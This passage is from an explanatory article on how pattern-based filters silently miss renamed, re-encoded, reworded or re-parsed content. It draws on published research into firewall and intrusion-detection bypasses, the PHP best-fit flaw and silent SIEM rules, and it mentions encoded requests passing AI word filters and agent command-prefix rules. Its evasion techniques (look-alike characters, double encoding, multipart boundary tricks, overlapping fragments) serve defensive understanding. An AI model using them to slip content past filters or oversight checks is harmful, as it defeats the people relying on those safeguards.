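# Why pattern-based safety rules fail silently when names, encodings or wording change

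## What does a pattern-based safety rule check?

A pattern-based rule in a computer system compares an item's form with a stored pattern to decide what to do with the item. The item might be an email, a command or a question typed into a chatbot, and the pattern might be a banned word or the first few words of a command. Mail servers, websites, company networks and AI products all use such rules, which work as long as items arrive in the form the rule writers expected.

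Suppose a company has a secret project named Bluebird, and its mail server holds every outgoing message that contains the word "Bluebird" until a reviewer has read it. The company then renames the project Kestrel. Staff keep writing about the same designs and prices under the new name, and the server sends these messages without review because they don't contain "Bluebird". The rule is still switched on and raises no alarm, so the only change the reviewers see is a shorter queue.

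Companies use rules much like this one. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules to route email* shows administrators how to block outgoing messages that contain any entry from a word list. It includes a sample rejection notice with instructions to keep internal acronyms and product names out of external mail.

A second company uses the opposite rule. Its server releases only mail labeled "public" and holds everything else. An administrator renames the label to "open" but forgets to update the rule. The server starts holding press releases and replies to customers, and staff complain within the hour.

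In both companies, a representation changed, meaning the form in which a thing reaches a rule: its name, spelling, encoding, phrasing or file format. The project was the same, and the label still meant that outsiders could read the message. Representation drift is a change of form that leaves the meaning or effect the same.

The first company's rule is a denylist, which permits everything except what the company has listed. The second company's rule is an allowlist, so it refuses anything the company hasn't listed. MITRE's *CWE-184*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives "blocklist" and the older "blacklist" as alternatives to "denylist". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a blocklist as a list of "specific elements that are blocked, per policy decision", and its *allowlist* entry has "allowed" in place of "blocked".

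Neither glossary entry covers the items that appear on no list, and those matter most here. What a system does with an item that matches nothing is its default. Another entry from NIST speaks of a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception", which is how the second company's server works. Kestrel mail matched nothing, so the first server's default sent it. Mail with the label "open" matched nothing either, and the second server's default held it. (Allowlists can fail quietly too, in other ways.)

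Both rules failed to match something they were written to cover, which is a missed match. The opposite error is an excess match, where a rule matches something outside its purpose. For example, the first server would also hold an employee's note to a birdwatching club about a bluebird in the car park. The employee will probably ask where the note went. Nobody asks about the Kestrel mail, because the sender wanted it to go, the recipient has it, and the reviewers don't know it exists. A failure that produces no error, alert or complaint is a silent failure.

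Recall is the number that would expose it. Recall is the share of all the items a rule should catch that it does catch:

recall = correct matches / (correct matches + missed matches)

If forty messages about the project leave in a month and all forty contain the word "Bluebird", the rule's recall is 40/40, or 100%. After the renaming, when none of them contain the word, recall is 0/40. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, would hardly change. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe a similar case in which a pie company wants to find the 100 posts about its pies among a million. A program that labels every post "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but has a recall of zero.

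### Four common kinds of rule

The simplest pattern-based rule is an exact list, which compares the words in a text with stored words and ignores their meaning. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes such a filter for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It blocks exact matches in user inputs and model responses. A customer can list up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and AWS suggests including competitor and product names. If the list contains "Bluebird", the filter still allows a sentence about "our bird project".

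A regular expression is a notation for describing a set of strings. Most characters stand for themselves, but a few have special meanings. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* gives the pattern `colou?r`, which matches both "color" and "colour" because the question mark makes the preceding letter optional. Wildcards match a range of characters. A full stop matches any single character, and `\d` matches any digit. The pattern `Blue.?bird` would therefore match "Bluebird", "Blue bird" and "Blue-bird", but not a different name such as "Kestrel".

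Anchors fix where a match must occur. A caret ties the pattern to the start of the text, and a dollar sign ties it to the end. In Microsoft's *Regular expressions in mail flow rules in Exchange Online*, the pattern `^fred@contoso` matches fred@contoso.com but not alfred@contoso.com. Without the caret, it would match both. A missing anchor can be serious on an allowlist. Suppose the second company's rule searches the label for `public`. It also matches "non-public", so the server releases mail it should hold. The pattern `^public$` would match only "public". MITRE's *CWE-777* lists this mistake as a distinct weakness. In one of its examples, a check meant to admit only letters and digits lacks anchors, so it passes any text that contains at least one letter or digit.

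A regular expression checks whether text contains a certain pattern of characters, regardless of what the text means. Microsoft's sample rule for US social security numbers looks for three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. It would match a part number in the same format but miss a real social security number written with spaces instead of hyphens. According to *Words and Tokens*, regular expressions are generally case-sensitive, while those in Microsoft's mail rules are not, so a pattern copied unchanged from one product to another may match different text.

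Prefix rules compare only the beginning of an item, usually word by word, and ignore the rest. They are common in software that decides which commands may run. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for this feature of the coding agent Codex, gives the example of a rule for `gh pr view`, a harmless command that displays a proposed code change. The rule matches any command that starts with those three words. If the user puts the option that names the code repository between `pr` and `view`, the rule no longer matches, because the pattern has to be an exact prefix. OpenAI includes this case among its own examples, so the behavior is intended. A mail rule for subject lines that begin with "Bluebird:" would likewise miss every reply that begins with "Re: Bluebird:".

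The keyword classifier is less obviously a pattern. It is a program that learns from labelled examples which words go with which category, and then adds up the evidence from the words in a new text. The version that Jurafsky and Martin explain, naive Bayes, treats a text as a bag of words, which means that it counts the words and ignores their order. For each category c it computes

score(c) = P(c) × P(w₁|c) × P(w₂|c) × …

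Here P(c) is the share of the training texts that belong to category c, and P(w|c) is how often the word w occurs in that category's texts, with one added to every count so that no word scores zero. The classifier picks the category with the highest score. A word that never occurred in training is left out of the calculation.

Their worked example trains a classifier on five tiny film reviews, three negative and two positive, and then tests it on "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with", which is not in the training reviews, and the other three words make the text negative by a margin of nearly two to one. "Foreseeable with zero fun" means the same, but "foreseeable" and "zero" are not in the training reviews either. That leaves only "fun", which occurred in a positive review. The same formula now gives 3/5 × 1/34, about 0.018, for negative and 2/5 × 2/29, about 0.028, for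 positive, so the classifier labels the text positive. A classifier trained on millions of messages will have seen "foreseeable" and "zero", but not a code name that the company made up last week.

### Form and effect

In all four cases, the rule tests form, while the person who wrote it cares about meaning or effect. The first company wanted to keep its designs from reaching a competitor, and the word "Bluebird" was a convenient sign that a message might contain them. How reliable that sign was depended on staff calling the project by that name, and the rule could not check whether they still did.

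In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tested this gap experimentally, using rules that scan a company's logs for signs of an intruder. For each rule, they tried to carry out the suspicious action on a Windows 10 machine and confirmed that the rule matched. They then looked for another way to write the command that did exactly the same thing without a match, and found one for many rules. This is possible because the rule compares the text of the command, and commands typed differently can make the operating system do the same thing.

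Labels have the same problem, even when they don't change over time. Microsoft's *Create and configure sensitivity labels and their policies* shows how to set up one label that appears as "Public" in English, "Publique" in French, "Publico" in Italian and "Oeffentlich" in German. A rule that compared the displayed word would work in only one language. Microsoft recommends that administrators refer to a label by its GUID, a long fixed identifier, because display names are not unique and could lead them to configure the wrong label.

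### Why people use patterns all the same

Pattern-based rules still have advantages, most obviously speed. *Words and Tokens* describes how software that splits text into words generally relies on regular expressions compiled into efficient machines, because this step runs before everything else and has to be very fast. The result is also deterministic, so an administrator who tests a rule on a message knows what it will do with the same message later.

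Patterns are also easy to explain. An employee who is told "We held your message because it contains the word Bluebird" can understand the reason and dispute it. Uetz and colleagues report that organisations prefer expert-written rules for detecting attacks because the rules find known attacks well, are simple to operate, and produce alerts that name the suspected attack, giving the analyst a starting point. The main alternative, software that flags unusual activity, often raises more false alarms than analysts can handle.

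Lists can also capture local knowledge. A general AI classifier for harmful content is unlikely to treat "Bluebird" as sensitive, but its owner can add the name to a list in a minute. Microsoft offers custom blocklists in its content moderation service for this reason. It says the built-in AI classifiers are enough for most needs, and the lists cover terms specific to one customer.

Pattern-based rules need upkeep. Jurafsky and Martin grant that handwritten rules can be parts of state-of-the-art systems, but call them fragile "as situations or data change over time". Writing a broader pattern helps only up to a point. Uetz and colleagues say that rules often leave gaps because the rule's author had one specific attack in mind and did not foresee the variations, or because a rule that covered them all would be too complex to run. Broader patterns also match more than they should. Microsoft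 warns that a badly written regular expression in a mail rule can match unintended messages and even lead to data loss.

### Innocent and deliberate drift

The company that renamed Bluebird was not trying to get round its own rule, and much drift is similarly innocent. People rename things, software suppliers change a format in an upgrade, and a colleague writes "BB" because it is shorter. Some drift is invisible to users. Office Watch's *Why Outlook's "Message Body Includes" Rule Misses too many emails* explains that a rule in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, can miss a keyword that looks normal on the screen, because the message's formatting code splits the word in two or the message uses an unusual encoding.

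Drift can also be deliberate. An employee who knows about the rule and wants to send the designs to a competitor writes "the blue one" and attaches the same file. Uetz and colleagues note that attackers may evade a rule on purpose or may just happen to type a command with slightly different arguments from those the rule covers, and they call both "evasion". Using one word for both makes sense because the rule is applied only to a string of characters, without any information about why someone chose them, so in either case the string fails to match and the default applies.

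Motive affects how often the failure happens. Someone who renames a project for reasons unrelated to the filter does it once, and may happen to choose a name that still matches, such as "Bluebird 2". But someone who wants to get past the filter can keep trying until a message goes through. If the rules are public, as many rules for detecting attacks are, they can test messages on a private copy first.

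## How does a change of name, encoding or wording break the match?

A pattern-based rule usually checks an item before a mail program, web application, operating system or person interprets or acts on it. Most of these recipients can handle more forms of the item than the rule's author wrote down. For example, a colleague will connect "BLUEBIRD", "Blue-bird" and "B1uebird" with the same project, but a case-sensitive rule for the exact word "Bluebird" matches none of them.

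Let F be the set of forms that the reader would take for the forbidden thing, and let R be the set of forms that match the pattern. Missed matches are the forms in F but not in R, and excess matches are those in R but not in F. Both kinds of error are absent only if F and R are the same.

Even if they start out the same, F can grow while the rule stays as it is. When the staff learned the name Kestrel, they gained a new way to refer to the old project. Similarly, an upgrade that lets a mail program open a new type of archive adds to the forms it can handle. Items in these new forms get past the unchanged rule.

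### Four kinds of change

Renaming something changes its label but not the thing itself. The spelling of "Kestrel" and "Bluebird" doesn't show that they name the same thing. The link is a fact about the company, and a program can use it only if someone has stored it, for instance in a table of former names. Many computer systems keep tables like this so that one file or mailbox can have several names.

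Re-encoding writes the same characters in another way. Base64, a scheme that mail programs use for attachments and some message texts, turns "Bluebird" into "Qmx1ZWJpcmQ=". The recipient's mail program decodes this before showing the message, so the recipient sees only "Bluebird". The method is published, and any program that recognises the encoding can reverse it. Some readers that weren't built as decoders can too, including the language models to which people send encoded requests. Look-alike characters have a similar effect on people, who read "B1uebird" as "Bluebird" without noticing the difference.

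Rewording expresses the same meaning in different words, as when an employee refers to the project as "the songbird designs" or "the drawings from Tuesday". No table or procedure connects these phrases with the project, so the recipient relies on knowing English and what happened on Tuesday. People can also reword commands. Uetz and colleagues sorted the edits that got past log-scanning rules into five types.

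Someone can also leave every forbidden word intact and change only the container, by putting the designs into a compressed archive, moving them to the second part of a two-part message or spreading them over several network packets. The rule has to unpack the container before it can compare anything, and if it does so differently from the recipient, it compares the wrong text.

### Why listing the variants does not end

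"Bluebird" has eight letters. Suppose each letter has three look-alikes, such as digits, accented letters or letters from another alphabet. Each position then has four options, and the number of spellings is

4⁸ = 65,536

If the writer may also put a hyphen into any of the seven gaps between letters, each gap has two states, which multiplies the total by 2⁷, or 128:

65,536 × 128 = 8,388,608

Amazon's word filter takes up to 10,000 items, so holding all the look-alike spellings would require 839 full lists. A fourth look-alike for each letter would raise the number of spellings to 50 million.

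A regular expression copes much better, because a single line can cover all 8,388,608 spellings with one set of characters for each letter and an optional hyphen between the sets. The number of spellings is therefore a bigger problem for exact lists than for patterns in general. But someone has to choose the sets, and the pattern misses any look-alike that person didn't think of. It also misses a full stop in place of a hyphen, or two hyphens in place of one. Adding more look-alikes to the sets would not make the pattern match "Kestrel".

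### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is also a proven limit on matching programs and commands by what they do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Does the same thing as this forbidden program" is such a property, so no procedure can correctly decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

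No checker can decide, for every program, whether it does the same thing as a forbidden program D. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose D prints the word "Bluebird". To find out whether some other program M finishes, we can write a new program that runs M, discards its output and then prints "Bluebird". The new program does the same thing as D if M finishes, and never prints anything if M runs forever. A perfect checker could therefore be used to decide whether any program M finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

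The theorem applies only to a procedure that must answer correctly about every program. Many individual pairs of programs are easy to compare, and a checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. A rule that refuses every program it can't prove harmless misses no harmful programs, but it also refuses many harmless ones.

Rice's theorem also applies only to languages powerful enough to express any computation. Regular expressions are weaker, and a procedure can decide whether two of them match exactly the same strings. English prose isn't a programming language, so rewording causes problems for a different reason. A narrow rule such as "hold every message that contains these eight letters in this order" can work perfectly. The theorem matters when someone expects a rule about the text of commands to catch everything with the same effect, in a language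 that can express any program.

### When two programs read the same input differently

Web requests and network traffic have fixed formats, so the theorem doesn't prevent programs from reading them correctly. Rules for them still fail, because a rule must first parse its input, or divide it into parts according to its format. A parsing discrepancy occurs when two programs read the same input as different content. If those programs are the rule and the recipient, the rule checks text that the recipient never uses.

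Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, explained how this happens to network intrusion detection systems, which are monitors that copy the traffic on a network and search it for strings known from earlier attacks. Computers send data in packets, which the network can split into fragments or deliver out of order, so the monitor has to reassemble the data before searching it. The receiving computer reassembles the data separately, often with different software.

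The two results can differ in two ways. The monitor may accept a packet that the receiving computer rejects, which Ptacek and Newsham call insertion. If someone sends "Bluebird" one letter at a time and adds an "x" in a packet that only the monitor accepts, the monitor searches "Bluexbird" while the computer receives "Bluebird". In evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the computer accepts, so it might search "Blueird". A stricter monitor is less open to insertion but more open to evasion, so no single level of strictness is safe for all the computers behind it.

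A monitor often can't tell from a packet alone whether the destination computer will receive it. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. A packet can therefore reach a monitor at the edge of the network but expire before it reaches a computer further in. To predict this, the monitor would need a map of the network. A computer also drops packets when it runs out of memory, which the monitor can't easily detect.

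Ptacek and Newsham tested four monitoring products with a request for a web script that had a well-known flaw. All four raised an alert when the request came in one packet and when it came one character at a time. The testers then split the request into IP fragments, as networks routinely do with packets that are too big for part of the route. The target computer could reassemble the request, but none of the products raised an alert in any of the fragmentation tests run on it. One product, Network Flight Recorder, could reassemble a fragmented packet in a separate test but still failed to find the pattern in a connection that arrived in fragments.

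These were products from the 1990s, and newer monitors do reassemble fragments. But fragments can still overlap, a problem that Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) studied in *Overlapping data in network protocols*. When two pieces carry different data for the same position, the receiving system may keep the older data, keep the newer data or ignore the pieces. The specifications of IPv4 and TCP, two of the internet's basic protocols, don't specify which it should do. Two pieces can overlap in nine ways, and the researchers tested each on four families of operating systems, giving 36 comparisons for each protocol. The table shows how often three widely used monitors assembled the pieces differently from the system they were guarding.

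| Monitor | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 4 of 36 (11%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| Suricata | 8 of 36 (22%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| Zeek | 9 of 36 (25%) | 28 of 36 (78%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |

The counts come from laboratory tests and measure openings an attacker could use, not actual attacks. Snort and Suricata do better than Zeek because administrators can specify which operating system runs at each address, and the monitor then imitates that system. But the imitations are based on studies from 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle some overlapping IPv4 fragments. Upgrading a protected computer can therefore create a gap in the monitor's coverage even if nobody has changed the monitor. Zeek uses one method for all systems, but users can set it to raise an alert whenever pieces overlap.

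Good results on simple cases don't guarantee good results on harder ones either. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) compared Snort and Suricata with current versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. Both monitors matched all three systems whenever two pieces of TCP data overlapped. When three pieces overlapped, Snort still always matched Windows, but every other pairing differed in some cases.

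### An experiment that left the harmful content alone

Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, tested whether web application firewalls still block an attack when only the request around it changes. These firewalls inspect requests to a website and block those that match patterns for known attacks. Behind each firewall, the researchers placed small applications built with popular web frameworks, the software libraries that many sites use to read requests. Every request contained a plain attack string that the researchers had already confirmed standard rules would block. A program then altered other parts of the request, such as its headers and the separators between its fields, but never the attack string.

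The researchers counted a bypass only if the request got through the firewall and the application then recovered the attack string. Most of the firewalls let through malformed requests that they couldn't parse, but many of those requests would be useless to an attacker because no application could parse them either. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses.

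The program sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls to six frameworks and to the HTTP module built into Node.js. After removing repeats and changes that made no difference, the researchers had 1,207 distinct bypasses. Of these, 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart forms and 299 used XML, all common formats for sending data to a website. These counts don't give a success rate, because the researchers removed repeats from the bypasses but not from the requests. An attacker needs only one request that works, and every framework accepted at least one.

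In the paper's results, attacks got past four of the five firewalls (Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity), although the abstract lists all five as bypassed. No request got an attack past the AWS firewall, and Akhavani and colleagues cite this as evidence that correct parsing prevents the problem. AWS, Azure and ModSecurity all ran version 3.0 of the same public rule set, so the difference probably lies in how they parse requests. The comparison isn't perfect, since AWS also ran rules of its own.

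One bypass requires only a small change to a multipart form, which separates its fields with a marker stated in a header at the top of the request. The header gives one marker outright and a second one in pieces, using an old provision for splitting long values. The firewall uses the first marker and finds a harmless field, while the framework joins the pieces, uses the second marker and finds the attack. Another group of bypasses omits the header that declares the data to be JSON. Some firewalls rely on that header to choose their checks, but some frameworks read the data as JSON without it.

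The researchers also tested whether real websites accept form data in more than one format. They collected 100 password-reset pages and excluded about half for reasons such as language. On the rest, they resubmitted ordinary form data, with no attack in it, as multipart data. More than 90% of these sites accepted both formats, so a sender can often choose the one that the firewall handles worst.

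A large public contest produced similar failures in December 2025. Researchers had just disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in the web library React that let outsiders run code on other people's servers. According to CyberScoop, the hosting company Vercel offered $50,000 for each verified way past its firewall and paid $1 million for 20 of them. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports 116 participants and 20 firewall updates in 48 hours.

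Positive Technologies' *Examples of bypassing the Vercel WAF via parser differential* (2026) describes cases in which the firewall stopped inspecting a request or decoded it wrongly, while the application could still read it. In *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, maple3142 and Ginoah attribute five of their ten bypasses to such parsing differences and the other five to a new way of producing the same effect inside the application. Better parsing would have stopped only the first five. The others resemble a reworded message, because the attacker got the same result with different content.

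### Text that Windows converted out of the rule's sight

A rule can also fail even when it parses its input correctly, because another program converts the text. The language PHP, which runs many websites, had a flaw of this kind for 12 years.

An older flaw, from 2012, affected PHP when it ran in a mode called CGI. The Apache web server could pass it the end of a web address as command-line options, which are the settings a user normally types after a program's name. Outsiders could use these options to read a site's source code or run their own code. Options begin with a dash, so PHP's developers wrote a check that ignored all options if the text from the web address began with a dash. This single-entry denylist needed a correction almost at once. In the bug thread from PHP (2012), a commenter pointed out that the proposed check missed a dash with a space before it. The later version skips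 leading spaces.

In *WorstFit*, Tsai and Splitline (2025) describe how they got past PHP's check. PHP receives the text from the web address in two copies. It checked one but took its options from the other, which arrives on the command line. On Windows, a program written in the traditional way receives its command line in an older character set, so Windows has to convert the text. If a character doesn't exist in the older set, Windows may substitute one that Microsoft considered similar, a practice known as "best fit". On computers set to Chinese or Japanese, this turns one character that isn't a dash into a dash. The check found no dash in its copy and allowed the options, and PHP then found a dash in the converted copy and applied them.

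According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2024-4577* (2024), the flaw affects PHP only on Windows in CGI mode with a best-fit character set. DEVCORE, the security company whose team found the flaw, adds in its *Security Alert* (2024) that XAMPP, a package for running PHP, was vulnerable on Windows by default. DEVCORE reported the flaw on 7 May 2024, and PHP's developers released a fix on 6 June. GCVE's *CVE-2024-4577* (2024) includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as active.

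For people who couldn't upgrade, DEVCORE published a temporary rule that blocks web addresses with the offending character in that position, but warned that it covers only the Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and Japanese settings. Best-fit conversions are hard to foresee because they differ between settings. Tsai and Splitline give the example of the yen sign, which becomes a backslash on a Japanese system and a "Y" on a Central European one, but stays a yen sign on most others. A developer who tests a rule on an English-language computer may never see the failure.

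The problem also affects Python and other languages, which add protective marks to a user's text before passing it to another program, so that the program treats the text as data. Tsai and Splitline showed that Windows can convert the text after this step and turn harmless characters into ones that undo the protection.

### Does it help to normalise first?

Normalisation converts equivalent forms to one standard form before the check. The rule writer no longer has to list every form, but does need a conversion that handles all of them.

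Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines several conversions for this purpose. In Unicode, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen. A conversion called NFC joins the letter and accent into one character. A stronger one, NFKC, also replaces variants, such as the full-width letters used in East Asian typography, with their ordinary forms. After NFKC conversion, a rule for "Bluebird" also matches the word written in full-width letters.

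Neither conversion turns the Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e" into a Latin "e", because they are different letters, and neither turns the digit "1" into an "l". The Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table of look-alikes, but it needs upkeep and covers only the pairs that someone has entered.

Stronger conversions also merge text that should stay distinct. NFKC turns 2⁵ (32) into 25. The look-alike table treats "m" and "rn" as equivalent, so "modem" matches "modern". In an example from Tsai and Splitline, Windows converts "√π⁷≤∞" to "vp7=8" on a system with Western European settings. If a rule compares text after such a conversion, harmless text will match. A designer could check the converted text but deliver the original. That keeps harmless text unaltered, but the recipient then reads something different from what the rule checked, which brings back the risk of a discrepancy.

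A rule must decode text written in encodings such as base64 or the percent codes in web addresses before checking it, and it must decode exactly as many times as the recipient does. In a web address, "%62" stands for "b" and "%25" stands for the percent sign, so decoding "%2562luebird" once gives "%62luebird", and decoding it again gives "bluebird". If the recipient decodes twice, a rule that decodes only once will miss the word. A rule that keeps decoding until nothing changes will find the word even when the recipient stops at "%62luebird".

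The rule also has to detect that the text is encoded. The eight letters of "Bluebird" are valid base64 and decode to six bytes of gibberish, so you can't tell from the characters alone whether a string is a word or a code. Two employees can also agree on a private code or encrypt a file. The server then has no means of decoding the message, and can only let it through or hold everything it can't read.

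A more direct remedy for parsing discrepancies is to use the recipient's own parser. Inside a single application, a developer can parse the input once, check the result and pass that same result on. A firewall or monitor that guards many different systems would have to imitate each of them. According to Aubard and colleagues, this means recording the right operating system for every address, in organisations where addresses change and the machines may number in the hundreds, and retesting the imitation as operating systems change.

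PHP's developers first tried to imitate Windows's character conversion, then abandoned that approach. Ehrhardt's *Fix GHSA-3qgc-jrrr-25jv* (2024), a set of patches for an older version of PHP, contains both of their repairs. The first ran the leading character through Windows's conversion function and ignored the options if the result was a dash. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8926* describes a way to bypass this repair, but it requires a Windows configuration that is unlikely to occur in practice.

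The developer Niels Dossche then wrote a second repair, which makes PHP ignore command-line options when it runs in CGI mode on Windows. Dossche explained that if the developers kept working around the operating system and Apache, "we'll be fighting that until eternity". This repair is simpler and no longer depends on how Windows converts characters, but it breaks any setup that relied on those options. PHP kept the check for a dash on Linux, where some scripts need the options.

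Akhavani and colleagues rewrite the request instead. Their tool, HTTP-Normalizer, sits in front of the firewall and parses each multipart request strictly according to the internet standards. It rejects requests that break the rules or use outdated features, and rebuilds the others from only their necessary components. The firewall and the application then receive the same simplified request, so they are much less likely to interpret it differently. A passive monitor of the kind that Ptacek and Newsham tested can't do this, because it receives only a copy of the traffic.

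*WAFFLED* states in its abstract that HTTP-Normalizer normalised or blocked every bypass in the study, but the researchers did not test it on all of them. The tool handles only multipart forms, so it does not stop the 856 bypasses that used JSON or XML. The researchers tested it on a sample of 63 of the 351 multipart bypasses, covering all 12 types they had found. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. This is good evidence that the method works for multipart forms.

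How much the tool would disrupt ordinary users is less clear. The researchers confirmed that it accepts valid examples from the test suites of three software projects, but live traffic also comes from old or poorly written software that doesn't follow the standards. Akhavani and colleagues acknowledge that firewall vendors may face such compatibility problems, and they don't blame the vendors for being lenient.

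None of these methods can handle rewording. A conversion can turn "B1ue-bird" back into "Bluebird" because most of the original letters are still there and the changed one has a known counterpart, but "the drawings from Tuesday" contains no part of the name to restore. A list of synonyms would help with some single words, but whether two words are interchangeable depends on the sentence. A trained language model can recognise many paraphrases that aren't in any table, but it would still need the information that Bluebird was renamed Kestrel.

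## Why does nobody notice when a rule stops matching?

A rule finds no match either when there is nothing to catch or when it misses something. In both cases the system applies its default and usually records nothing, so nobody can tell from the rule's log which happened.

Suppose a company's staff send 1,000 messages a day that break its confidentiality policy, and the mail rule has a recall of 90%. The rule raises 900 alerts and misses 100 messages. Then alerts drop to 450 a day. A training course may have persuaded half the senders to stop, leaving 500 violations, of which the rule catches 450 and misses 50. Or half the senders may have started using a new name for the project that the rule doesn't match. In that case there are still 1,000 violations, and the rule catches 450 but misses 550, including all 500 that use the new name.

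| | Violations | Alerts | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Half the senders stop | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Half the senders change their wording | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 45% |

If every alert is correct, the number of alerts is the number of violations multiplied by recall, but the company knows only the number of alerts. A count of 450 could also come from 4,500 violations and a recall of 10%. A manager might think leaks have halved when the number of messages getting out has risen from 100 to 550.

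Reading the alerts more closely may not help, because senders disappear from the log whether they stopped sending the messages or changed their wording. Total mail volume isn't much of a clue either. If the company sends a million messages a day, 500 fewer is a change of 0.05%. To tell which happened, someone would have to read a sample of the mail that matched no rule.

A sudden halving of alerts might prompt someone to investigate, but drift can also be gradual. If 2% of the remaining senders switch to new wording each week, the daily count falls from 900 to 882 in the first week. Counts of independent events that average 900 a day typically vary by about 30, so a drop of 18 is well within normal variation. After a year the rule raises about 315 alerts a day, and its recall has fallen to 32%. By then the decline is obvious on a chart, but it looks like a steady fall in the behavior the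 rule is meant to catch.

### A search that found no visa

A single search can be just as ambiguous. On 18 November 2009, the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab met officers at the US embassy in Abuja because he was worried that his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. The State Department checked whether the son had a US visa. He did, but a misspelling of his name initially led the department to believe that he had no valid visa, according to a White House review (2010). On 25 December, Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb on a flight to Detroit. It failed to explode but caught fire, and it injured him and two other passengers.

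KPBS (2010) reported that the misspelling was in the database. A misspelling in the search would have had the same effect, since the two strings would still have differed. A search for someone who has no visa also finds nothing, so the empty result gave staff no particular reason to try another spelling.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) criticised the consular officer for not using all the available tools. These included a "fuzzy logic" search, which also accepts near matches, and a search by passport number, which doesn't depend on the name's spelling. The committee thought these would probably have found the visa.

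Investigators disagreed about whether finding it would have kept him off the plane. The White House review concluded that officials would have revoked the visa only if the intelligence agencies had first pieced together what they knew and put him on a watchlist. The Senate committee thought the State Department already had enough information to revoke the visa and should have used its own judgement.

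The visa was only part of the first of 14 points of failure the committee listed. Another was a CIA office's search for his name, which was too limited to find the key reports about him. The committee acknowledged that this was easier to see in hindsight, because the relevant intelligence had been among thousands of other reports. The misspelling therefore can't be blamed entirely for the attack, but it is a well-documented case of officials treating a missed match as proof that there was nothing to find.

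### Rules that stay silent for years

Many security rules normally raise no alerts. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied 130,000 rules that a security company used to monitor hundreds of clients' networks. The rules raised more than 62 million alerts, but 0.5% of the rules produced over 80% of them, and the vast majority never raised any. Some of these silent rules were presumably written for attacks that never came, while others may have been unable to match attacks that did, and the alert log is empty in both cases.

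Waiting for an alert is a slow way to find out. Suppose an attack of a certain kind happens once a year on average, at random times, and a working rule catches 90% of such attacks. The chance that this rule raises no alert for t years is

P(silence) = e^(−0.9t)

A working rule therefore has a 93% chance of staying silent for a month and a 41% chance of staying silent for a year. A broken rule is certain to stay silent, so a quiet month is only weak evidence that the rule is broken. The chance that a working rule has stayed silent drops below 5% only after about three years and four months. For the mail rule, which normally raises 900 alerts a day, an hour of silence during office hours would be enough to reach that threshold.

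Some rules can never match anything, and many systems don't treat this as an error. Many companies use SIEM (security information and event management) software to collect logs from their computers and online services in one place and run rules over them. Each rule looks for a value in a named field. If a supplier's upgrade renames the field "user_name" to "username", a rule that still looks in the old field may find it empty every time and so never match.

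Even new rules can have this problem. Hanley (2026), in *KQL Detection of the Week*, reviewed 22 new rules for Microsoft's security products. More than half relied on a field or other value that might not exist in a given company's data, and would fail silently if it was missing.

CardinalOps, a company whose software finds broken rules, has estimated several times how common they are. Its first estimate, in BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk* (2021), was that an average of 25% of SIEM rules would never fire, mainly because the software did not extract a field correctly or a log source did not send the required data. The figure was 15% in BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks* (2022), 12% in SiliconANGLE's *CardinalOps report finds broken rules in SIEM systems increase cyberattack risks* (2023), more than 18% in Security Boulevard's *We Love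 What's Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!* (2024) and 13% in Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2025).

These figures are weak evidence of a trend because the samples changed from year to year, from 3,000 rules in SiliconANGLE's *Report finds enterprise SIEM tools are underperforming in cyberthreat detection* (2024) to more than 13,000 in BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025). A rise or fall may reflect which organisations were sampled. CardinalOps also had a commercial interest in finding broken rules. Still, every estimate was above 10%, and the faults CardinalOps describes are easy to understand.

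In July, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cribl buys AI-native threat detection engineering startup CardinalOps* that CardinalOps has a new owner. The nearest figure for 2026 comes from another security company, Conifers, which assessed 14,652 rules among its own customers. Conifers found that 47% of the rules in the average organisation needed attention, according to *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026). This figure isn't comparable with those from CardinalOps, because Conifers also counted duplicate rules and rules that raise too many false alarms. All of these rules, including those that could never fire, still appeared as "deployed" on the dashboards that managers use to see which attacks they have covered.

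The CardinalOps figures leave out rules that have only partly failed. A mail rule whose recall has dropped from 90% to 45% still raises alerts every day, so it would not count as broken.

### Complaints come from one side

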